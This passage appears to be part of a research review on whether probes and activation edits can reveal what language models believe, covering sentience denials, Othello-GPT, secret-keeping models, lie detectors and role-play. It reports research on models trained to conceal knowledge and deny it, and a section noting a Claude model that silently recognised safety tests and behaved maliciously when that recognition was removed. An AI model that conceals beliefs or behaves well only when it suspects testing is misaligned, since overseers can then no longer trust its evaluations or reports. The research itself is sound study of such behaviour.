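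Gekhman and colleagues have a fairly strong case if "beyond outputs" means that a system represents something it would not output if asked directly. Their case is much weaker on the most ambitious reading, where two systems with the same output dispositions represent different things. Both readings also require the activations to represent the answer, and a high K shows only that the answer can be decoded from them. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* that a probe could detect almost perfectly when an earlier step in a calculation contained an error, but the probe's score hardly predicted whether the model would go on to give a wrong answer.

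### Checking models' denials of sentience

Researchers have also used truth probes on questions with no known answer. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters whether they were sentient. Models mostly answer that they are not, but they might have learned to give that answer whatever their internal states represent. Kaiser and Enderby tested whether the models' activations matched their denials.

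They wrote 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and asked each one about "you", about large language models and about humans. They also asked a negated version of every question. They trained the probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises (yes) and whether large language models can secrete digital pheromones (no).

The researchers needed to stop the probes from just predicting what the model was about to say. During parts of the training, they instructed the model to answer "yes" to every question or "no" to every question, so its answers were often false. They also included questions about dangerous knowledge, such as whether the model knows how to assemble a firearm from parts. Models may deny having such knowledge because of their safety training, and the researchers assumed the true answer was always "yes".

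Qwen3 32B's average probability of answering "yes" was 0.97 for questions about humans, 0.08 for questions about language models and 0.12 for questions about itself. The most accurate probe, a logistic regression, gave average scores of 0.98, 0.04 and 0.07. When the researchers told the model to say "yes" to everything, it claimed to be sentient almost every time, but the probe's average score for those claims stayed below 0.25. Results for the larger Llama and GPT-OSS models were similar.

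Kaiser and Enderby reasonably give less weight to two other kinds of probe, whose scores were often incoherent and tended to follow the model's answers. When the model answered "yes" to questions such as "Is it true that you are not conscious?", these probes scored "yes" below 0.5 on average. This might suggest that the model privately took itself to be conscious, but the probes often gave low scores to the positive version of a question as well. For one of them, the average score for the model's claims of sentience rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 when the model was told to say "yes".

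Kaiser and Enderby also tested the logistic probe on new questions about cybersecurity, fraud and manipulation. The model denied having knowledge that it very likely had, but the probe's scores for "yes" were close to 1. They take this as evidence that the probe can detect untruthful denials, and conclude that the denials of sentience are sincere.

This test is less convincing than it looks, for the reason Jayabahu's game illustrates. In training, the true answer to "do you know about" some dangerous subject was always "yes". A probe could have learned that rule and applied it to fraud and hacking without detecting any conflict between what the model said and what it believed. Questions about dangerous skills the model lacks would help tell these explanations apart, because a probe that had learned only the rule would wrongly score them as "yes" too.

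It is also unclear whether a low probe score for "you are conscious" reflects what the model believes about itself or only what most people say about language models. The two are hard to separate, since a model could have learned what to believe about itself from what people write. Training a model to deny that it is sentient could likewise change its internal states as well as its answers. Its denials would then be sincere, but they would be little evidence of whether it is sentient. People can also be sincere and wrong about their own experience.

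The more likely a probe is to detect a hidden belief if there is one, the more a null result counts against that belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model secretly believes it is sentient, and that the probe would raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if the model had no such belief. Finding nothing should lower her estimate to about 2 per cent if the probe would detect the belief 80 per cent of the time, but only to about 9 per cent if it would detect it 20 per cent of the time.

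Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. Kaiser and Enderby measured their probe's accuracy on bruises, pheromones and dangerous knowledge, and a belief about one's own experience might take a different form in the activations. To measure how often the probe would detect such a belief, researchers would need a model that denied being sentient, and good independent reason to think it believed that it was.

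## Intervention experiments on whether decoded content is used

Even a perfect probe cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. To test this, researchers change the network's activations during a run and observe the effect on its outputs. If an internal state represents Canberra as Australia's capital and the model uses that state, changing it should affect the model's answers as a change of mind about the capital would.

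### What a change of mind predicts

Suppose a researcher edits a model's internal state so that it represents Melbourne, rather than Canberra, as Australia's capital. If the model now thought Melbourne was the capital, it would say that the capital is in Victoria and about 700 kilometres from Sydney, instead of 250. It would still say that Paris is the capital of France and that Canberra is inland. Both kinds of answer matter equally. If the edited model replied "Melbourne" to every question, the edit would have given it a verbal habit rather than a new view about the capital.

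There are several ways to make such an edit. Researchers can remove a state, which they call ablation. They can patch it, which means overwriting it with values from another run. Or they can steer the model by adding a chosen direction v to the activations h, so that

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. A large enough push in any direction may change an answer, so a careful experiment also tries random directions of the same length.

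In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is relevant to a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour, but its role is the job it does. Removing a radio's fuse silences the radio, for example, but the fuse doesn't store the music. They recommend identifying a role by working out in advance which effects an edit should have and what it should leave unchanged.

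### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The classic experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of the squares played, never a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games could not explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, did almost as well.

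A probe could classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 per cent on an untrained network. To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations.

1. They gave the network an unfinished game and used the probe to read the board from the activations for the last move.
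2. They picked one square, such as E6, and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
3. They adjusted the activations x in small steps, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board. Training a probe changes the probe to fit the activations, whereas this changes the activations to fit the probe.
4. They let the next layer run and made the same adjustment there, and so on up to the last layer.
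5. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

The edit had to be repeated because later layers also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which still fit the original board. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its old colour. After further edits in later layers, the new colour stayed.

For an edited board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. Over another 1,000 positions that could never arise from legal play, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the network cannot have been matching those edited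 states to games it had seen.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues simplified the edit by adding a single direction at each layer instead of making repeated small adjustments. They used directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that editing one layer of Othello-GPT already had some effect. It compares the layers to scratch paper on which the network gradually works out the board while also reading from it, so a researcher may have to edit several layers to control what the network reads.

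The main dispute concerns the probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a simple rule that records where each player put a disc and ignores colour changes. A linear probe for black and white was right about 74 per cent of the time, which is worse than the rule, but one for "mine" and "theirs" was right about 99 per cent of the time, which is far better. This result supports the claim that the network tracks the board, provided the board is described from the viewpoint of the player to move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence than the original work, but similar features are evidence of what the models encode, not of whether they use it.

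The change from "black" to "mine" also shows that an edit can succeed without establishing which description of the content is right. When black is about to move, turning a disc from white to black is the same edit as turning it from "yours" to "mine", and it makes the same moves legal. Li and colleagues' edits worked although they had described the state in terms that fit the network less well. Testing which description is right requires comparing positions where black is to move with positions where white is, because a black disc is "mine" in the first case and "yours" in the second.

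### Hazards that a model missed

Othello-GPT is a tiny network with one task, and the researchers knew the correct board at every step. Attempts to do the same with a medical assistant went much worse. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that called for action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, or 45.1 per cent. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45.1 per cent from the AUROC, treated as 98.2 per cent, and report the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

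That subtraction mixes two scales. The AUROC depends only on how the probe orders the cases, whereas the 45.1 per cent figure is a sensitivity, which depends on the model's threshold for answering "hazard". A model that ranked every case perfectly but flagged only the worst ones could have a sensitivity of 45 per cent and an AUROC of 1, while one that called everything hazardous would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent and no ability to tell the cases apart. The probe and the model can be compared by the share of all 400 cases they classified correctly, which was about 96 per cent for the probe and 70 per cent for the model.

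Even the 26-point gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers classified the model's answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", so they missed answers that advised a care coordinator to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the sensitivity from 45.1 to 72.9 per cent, which means that about half of the hazards first counted as missed were in the model's answers.

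The probe's score is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model had worked out which patients were in danger. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and 66 per cent of those were hazardous. The other half were real patient messages, and only 6 per cent of those were hazardous. A probe that only distinguished the two halves would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Probes on the earliest layer already reached 0.96, which suggests that much of the information they used was in the wording of the cases.

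Basu and colleagues then tried four methods of using the decoded information to improve answers. Two pushed Qwen's activations in the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones. A third used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with hazards. The fourth used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes part of its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that a user can turn up or down.

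| Edit | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 20 hazard-related concepts off | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Turn 20 random concepts off | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Set 20 autoencoder features to their average for detected hazards | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
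| Push layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, random concepts did as well as relevant ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Only the strong pushes in Qwen corrected clearly more hazards than they lost. Pushes at a strength of 1 corrected as many as they lost.

Even the best result is hard to interpret. The counts cover only hazardous cases, so a push that made the model warn more often in every case, hazardous or not, would also look like a correction. The direction may also be partly wrong. The researchers computed it by comparing detected with "missed" hazards, but many of the missed ones differed only in phrasing, so the push may simply have made the model more likely to write "call your doctor".

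Basu and colleagues conclude that being able to read a model's knowledge does not mean being able to correct its errors. That is fair for the methods and models they tested, but their results do not show that Qwen makes no use of what the probe reads.

### How the response to steering develops

Models may also become easier to correct as they learn. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked this in Pythia, a family of open models with published copies from many stages of training. Each prompt paired six names with six one-word tasks, added some distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. The researchers trained a probe to read the right task from the model's activations. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's.

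Early in the training of Pythia 1.4B, a push in the right direction corrected 1.9 per cent of the model's errors. By the end of training it corrected 66.8 per cent, while a push of the same length in a wrong direction corrected 7.7 per cent. The push in the right direction also raised accuracy over all trials, including those the model already had right, from 32 to 75 per cent at the end of training. At an earlier stage, it had slightly lowered accuracy.

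This improvement may not mean that the model gradually learns to use the state the probe reads, because the push depends on the probe's choice of target, which also improves. To see how much the choice of target mattered, Ravulapalli and Chadha compared these pushes with pushes towards the answer they knew to be right.

| Training step | Errors | Corrected by pushing towards the right answer | Corrected by pushing towards the probe's answer | Corrected by a random push |
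|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, the model already responded to a push towards the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Much of the later improvement may therefore have come from a better probe. The saved results do not record how often the probe chose the right target, so they can't show how much. The researchers add that a successful push does not show that the model uses the same direction without intervention.

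They also give an example showing that an error need not mean information was lost on the way to the output. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1, and suppose a model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always lower, so the model always answers 0. But the score for answer 1 is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the right answer can be worked out from it. On the errors of the fully trained Pythia, a decoder given only the scores for the candidate answers did about as well as one given the final activations. As with hidden knowledge about spouses and novels, information missing from the model's answers may still be in its scores.

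### Representations that a model can put into words

So far, the researchers had chosen in advance what to look for. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, started instead from what a model is in a position to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to write "spider", either immediately or later in the text. To find these directions, they compute

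J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

This measures how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer at the same or a later token t′, averaged over a thousand texts. Averaging picks out words the model could say if the occasion arose, not just words it is about to say in one context.

Only about 25 of these verbalizable representations are active at a time, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the network's activations. They carry meaningful content only in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. A model can also activate them when instructed to. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the most active word in several layers, though the model wrote only about the painting.

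Gurnee and colleagues swapped decoded words in the model's activations to test whether the model reasons with them. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and "spider" was active in its middle layers although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, and the model answered "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

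Swapping the animals had its effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Another experiment comes closest to testing whether an edit can change a model's answers as a change of belief would. Researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model as it processed prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent, and all three answers changed to fit China. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the edit succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original word was only weakly active, so the model may have represented the concept in some other form.

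The rest of the network carries information about the same concepts but has less influence on this kind of reasoning. For 90 prompts, the researchers averaged the model's activations over many texts that implied the same concept, then split the average into a verbalizable part and a remainder. Swapping the verbalizable part changed the answer as predicted 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, did so only 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers held the verbalizable part fixed.

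Some tasks do not depend on these representations. After the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked, the model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. All eight passages produced this pattern. A model's report about a text and its handling of the text can therefore depend on different internal states. A dispositionalist would have trouble saying which language the edited model believes the passage is in, much as with the in-between cases Schwitzgebel describes.

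The researchers defined these directions by their effect on what the model says, so that effect is expected. The results on reasoning are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that the model will use "ant" to work out how many legs an ant has. The definition also limits the method to concepts that fit in a single token and would influence the model's words in some context, so it can't reveal a representation that has no bearing on anything the model would ever say.

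### Asking a model about its own states

A researcher can ask a model whether it notices an edit to its activations, instead of observing how the edit changes its other answers. Jack Lindsey, at Anthropic, introduced a test of this kind called concept injection. The researcher adds the activations for a concept while the model reads a prompt, tells the model that someone may have planted a thought, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Frontier models can sometimes detect and identify the concept. Because a model that always said yes would catch every injection, its answers are evidence of detection only if it rarely claims to detect a thought when nobody has planted one.

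Detecting an injected thought may also be easier than identifying it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who studied the effect in 2026, call it "content-agnostic" in the title of their paper. Gurnee and colleagues ran a version that mainly tests naming the thought. When they made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by claiming to have detected a thought, it was most likely to name an elephant, though they had injected nothing. The word "elephant" was already active while the model was reading the question. When they injected "lightning" there instead, the model named lightning when it had to identify the thought, and not earlier. This worked for most of the concepts they tried. The model's answer therefore depended on an internal state, but the elephant result shows that a model made to report an implanted thought can name one even when nothing was implanted.

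*Don't Ask* (2026), by Martorell and Bianchi, reports that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of detection in models' activations even when the models wrote that they had noticed nothing.

Martorell and Bianchi studied a more ordinary kind of self-report, in which a model rates its own state on a scale. Developers sometimes ask for such ratings, for example when assessing AI welfare. The researchers held 100 conversations with each of eight open models. After every reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They also trained a probe for each state and took a reading from it before and after asking for the rating.

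Steering along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, by about one or two points on average. However, the ratings had little to do with the states as they were before the question, which weakens the steering result as evidence that the ratings report those states. Where the two were correlated, the probe's earlier reading explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Over a conversation, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus went down while the ratings went up.

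The readings taken after the question matched the ratings better because the question had changed the state. Asking it moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, as did asking how long the last reply had been. The ratings were also not very specific. A rating matched its own probe most closely in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and a model's rating of its own state resembled its rating of the user's. In the two models where the researchers also tried random directions, only half of the probes affected the ratings more than every random direction did.

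A thermometer has the same problem if it is much colder than the drop of water it measures. Warming the drop would change the reading, but the reading would still not match the drop's temperature before it was measured. Martorell and Bianchi tested models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models might do better, but they saw no sign of improvement with size in the range they tested.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active verbalizable representations in Claude models, the models described their own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language, and they described a person opening a long-awaited letter the same way. The suppressed content seems to support writing about anyone's experience, not only the models' own, so the change in their self-descriptions is weak evidence that they had been reporting experiences of their own.

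### Unspoken recognition of a test

Developers have a practical reason to look for content that a model does not mention, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Gurnee and colleagues report that in some safety tests, representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active inside a Claude model although its answer showed no sign of suspicion. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously, which it had not done before.

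If the interpretation is right, the model took the situation to be a test, did not say so, and acted differently because of it. That would be much closer to an unspoken belief than a state that only a probe can detect would be. Good behaviour in a test could then be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Asking the model whether it suspects a test would not be a safe substitute for reading its activations, because the question could create the suspicion.

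Another explanation is that removing any active content makes a model behave worse, whatever the content is about. To rule this out, a researcher can remove unrelated words that are just as active and check whether the behaviour stays the same. She can also make the original edit in situations the model shows no sign of treating as a test, where the edit should have little effect.

### What an edit cannot show

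An edit can produce an effect that never occurs in the unedited network. Neurosurgeons can make a patient's arm move by stimulating her brain, but that does not show that the same activity caused the movement the last time she waved. The risk is greatest when the edit sets a value far outside its normal range. In one condition of the clinical study, Basu and colleagues set concepts in Steerling to 1, although no concept had risen above 0.63 in any of the 400 cases. The model's behavior in that condition is weak evidence of how it normally handles a patient with chest pain.

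Researchers can reduce this risk by using values that the network produces itself, as Gurnee and colleagues do when they swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant". They can also check whether natural differences in the state accompany the same output differences that the intervention produces. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, steering changed the ratings, but the natural state before the question barely predicted them.

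A failed edit does not prove that the network does not use the information. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" did not stop the model from writing Spanish, but to continue the passage in Spanish, the model must have used information about the language that was held somewhere the edit did not reach. Other parts of a network can also compensate when one part is removed. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components partly compensated when researchers removed attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing normally when researchers briefly silence a certain brain region, but recover if the damage is permanent.

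The edit may also have failed. In the clinical study, changing the autoencoder's features had no effect on any answer, and neither did changing random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But they had trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, so it may have found poor features. Before drawing conclusions from such a result, one would want to see the same method change another answer that it should change.

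Even with these limits, an intervention could distinguish model A from model B, because B is a table of stored answers and has no Canberra state to edit. An interpretationist could accept this result and still attribute the same beliefs to the unedited A and B, since she would regard the edited A as a different system with a different belief.

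## Experiments on models whose concealed or assigned content is known

Kaiser and Enderby's probe found no sign that models privately believe they are sentient, but nobody knew how often it would detect such a belief if one existed. Researchers can measure a method's success rate if they decide in advance what content a model will hold. They can train a model to use a piece of information while denying that it has it, tell a model to play someone with false opinions, or train one on documents that state something false. They then know what the method should find and can check its results.

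Scoring a probe against the content a model was trained to hold assumes that the training worked. If the model learned to deny something without acquiring the information behind the denial, a probe that finds nothing is correct, but the researchers will score it as wrong.

### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to act on a secret and deny knowing it. The first kind plays a guessing game and gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever saying it. The second follows an encoded instruction about the style of its reply without revealing the instruction. The third treats every user as a woman (or, in another version, as a man) but claims to know nothing about the user's gender.

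The training data never stated the secret word or the user's gender outright, so the models had to infer them. To check that the gender models had done so, the researchers gave them 400 new two-choice questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, such as how much iron the user needs each day. The trained models did about as well as the original model when the prompt stated the user's gender.

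A small language model then acted as an auditor, reading one exchange with a secret-keeping model and guessing the secret. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. A stronger model scored the closest of the five from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real instruction. In some trials, the auditor also received words or descriptions that the researchers had decoded from the secret-keeping model's activations with tools such as the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

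| What the auditor had | Secret word | Encoded instruction (score) | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary exchange | 42% | 24 | 52% |
| The same, plus decoded activations | 85% | 49 | 85% |
| A direct question about the secret and the reply | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| The same, plus decoded activations | 4% | 52 | 87% |
| The same, plus the best text-only method | 7% | 97 | 98% |

The auditor learned almost nothing from the replies alone, since it could get the user's gender right half the time by guessing. Decoded activations helped a good deal in most cases. Activations decoded in the same way from the original model did not, apart from a small gain on the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The auditor was therefore using something that training had put into the activations.

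These figures are for the best of four decoding methods for each secret, so they overstate how easy the activations are to read. After direct questions about gender, the best method led to a correct guess 87 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 66 per cent for the other three. The method that worked best for gender scored 1 per cent on the secret word, so an auditor facing an unknown secret would not know which method to trust.

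The secret word was easy to decode while the model was giving hints but almost impossible to decode when someone asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the model can refuse a direct request without retrieving the word. The word would then be stored in the weights but absent from the activations during the refusal, so a probe's failure to find it there would be poor evidence that the model lacked the secret.

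The most successful methods for uncovering the instruction and the user's gender sampled text from the model in unusual ways, without using activations. The model would not reveal either secret when asked, but it did reveal them in these samples, so both were still among its output dispositions.

### Whether the trained models held the content

The auditor's results rest on the assumption that the gender models had settled on a gender. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this assumption in *Did you lie?*. They wanted to evaluate lie detectors, which requires models that believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is some other colour. Training might instead have made it believe the claim or produce the sentence as a reflex.

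A review of seven families of trained models that other researchers had released found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For the models trained to hide a belief about the user's gender, the reviewers wrote new tasks in which gender matters but the question does not mention it. One task was to translate a first-person sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where some word endings depend on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The 2025 model that should have taken its users to be women assumed they were men 23 per cent of the time. When an auditor guesses wrong about such a model, the error may come from the model's inconsistent information about the user's gender rather than from the auditor's method.

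Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, which write out their reasoning before answering. One reasoned that the user was female, used feminine forms in its French translation, and told the user it had no information about her gender. The researchers kept only exchanges where the reasoning mentioned the hidden content. On new tasks, gender models built on an older base model acted on the assigned gender 60 per cent of the time, and those built on a newer one did so 78 per cent of the time.

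The study tested three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
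| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities for unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did well when a prompt told an ordinary model to lie, but much worse on the trained models. The first probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, although its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies above honest answers. The researchers had set its threshold on ordinary conversations, and that threshold no longer separated the scores for lies from those for honest answers. As with Villuri and colleagues' small model, part of the failure came from turning a useful ranking into a yes-or-no answer.

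A fourth detector, a language model that read the whole transcript including the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage.

Cooney and colleagues point out that this difficulty is circular. To confirm that a model is lying, a researcher must establish what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Researchers building a test set can therefore label as lies only those that some method can detect. If a model concealed a belief so well that no method could find it, they would leave its lies about that belief out of the test set or label them honest.

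### Models playing a role

In role-play, researchers assign opinions to a character, and they usually have good evidence of what the model says when it isn't playing one. They don't know whether the model takes on the character's opinions or only voices them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using 15 historical characters, including Darwin and Aristotle. For each character, they wrote false claims the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false claims the character would have rejected on the same topics.

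They induced the roles in four ways, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B:

- a prompt that described the character;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed before the conversation;
- further training on 300 answers written in character;
- a longer course of character training, based on a written account of the character's voice and worldview.

The comparison models had emergent misalignment, meaning they had become harmful in many ways after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as bad medical advice.

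A truth probe's raw scores are hard to compare across models, so Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled them for the trained models:

r = (s − m_F)/(m_T − m_F)

Here s is the score of a claim, and m_F and m_T are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements. If false statements average −2 and true ones 3, a claim that scores −1 has r = 0.2. If the model came to treat a false claim as an ordinary truth, the claim's r would rise from around 0 to around 1.

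The experiments also tested the model's behaviour. In one test, the model had to assert the claim and then respond to the challenge "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, it was asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in r | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
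| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers named itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, yet it usually gave up the character's false claims when challenged, often without leaving the role. When a claim was true and the character would have accepted it, the model stood by it 65 per cent of the time. The prompt and the biographical questions also changed what the model said without moving the character's false beliefs into the range of true statements.

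The roles did affect the scores. With every method, false claims the character would have believed scored higher on the raw scale than false claims the character would have rejected. The gap was 0.86 for the prompt, 0.46 for 32 biographical questions, 0.93 for training on 300 answers and 0.56 for the longer training. These gaps arose mostly because the claims the character would have rejected scored lower, not because the claims the character would have believed scored as true.

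The comparison with emergent misalignment is less even than it looks in the table. The rise of 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, and these moved more than any others. The character figures cover everything the researchers thought the character would have believed. At a later layer, the longer character training raised those beliefs by 0.20 relative to the matched claims.

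Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief, and their figures give this concern some support. After the model was trained on 300 answers, the characters' false beliefs had an average r of 0.43, up only 0.05. They therefore started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods, before the model took on any character. The model may have been unsure about some of these beliefs, but a probe that responded to familiar claims would give the same result, since people wrote about some of them, such as the aether, for a long time.

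The probe's readings did predict behaviour. The model stood by about 7 per cent of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. The relationship also held when the researchers used the change in a claim's score instead of the score itself, to account for the possibility that a model defends familiar claims more readily.

### Recovering a default belief

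In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could recover a model's default belief, the answer it would give as an ordinary assistant, while it was playing a character who denied that belief. To identify default beliefs, they asked three models each question five times with a plain assistant prompt and kept only the questions where the answers agreed with the facts.

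The researchers had models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A model's answer would be that the 1969 Moon landing was real when it played an assistant, and that the government had filmed it on a set when it played a conspiracy theorist. The researchers collected 8,916 such answers and tested eight earlier probes.

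At first, most of the probes seemed to work, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer came with the assistant prompt and every false one with a character prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer broke an instruction. For example, they told the model to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the probe's scores for "(13)" and "[11]".

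| Probe, on Llama 3.3 70B | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain factual statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same, adapted to chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained on true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

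An AUROC of 0.03 means the probe almost always scored the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. Seven of the eight earlier probes did worse than chance on this test. The eighth scored 0.96, but with separate prompts its AUROC was 0.20, meaning it usually scored false answers above true ones. Its success here is therefore not evidence that it detects truth.

To build a probe without this fault, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples that instructed the model to give the wrong answer. A probe that tracked obedience would fail on these examples. The new probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 with the character prompts in all three models. It also passed two further tests, one where the wrong answer was more likely and one where a character privately believed it, but the researchers had designed its training with those problems in mind. In one of the other models, the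 "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests but had an AUROC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so something else must have caused its errors.

The new probe's success is good evidence that true answers can still be distinguished from false ones using a model's activations while it plays a character who rejects the true ones. It doesn't establish that the probe detects default belief, because the researchers removed every question on which the assistant was wrong. On the remaining questions, a probe for truth and a probe for default belief would give the same results. Researchers could tell which one they have by testing it on questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong. Since default belief consists in what the model says outside the role, they can usually discover it by removing the role and asking.

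These results also weaken Sturgeon and colleagues' evidence. They too trained probes on plain factual statements outside any chat, and a probe trained this way did poorly on the same model in the later study. Their own probe did better when they checked it on ordinary statements in chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 at the later of the two layers they used. But that check did not involve a character prompt, so the movements they found under role-play could be small partly because the probe was insensitive.

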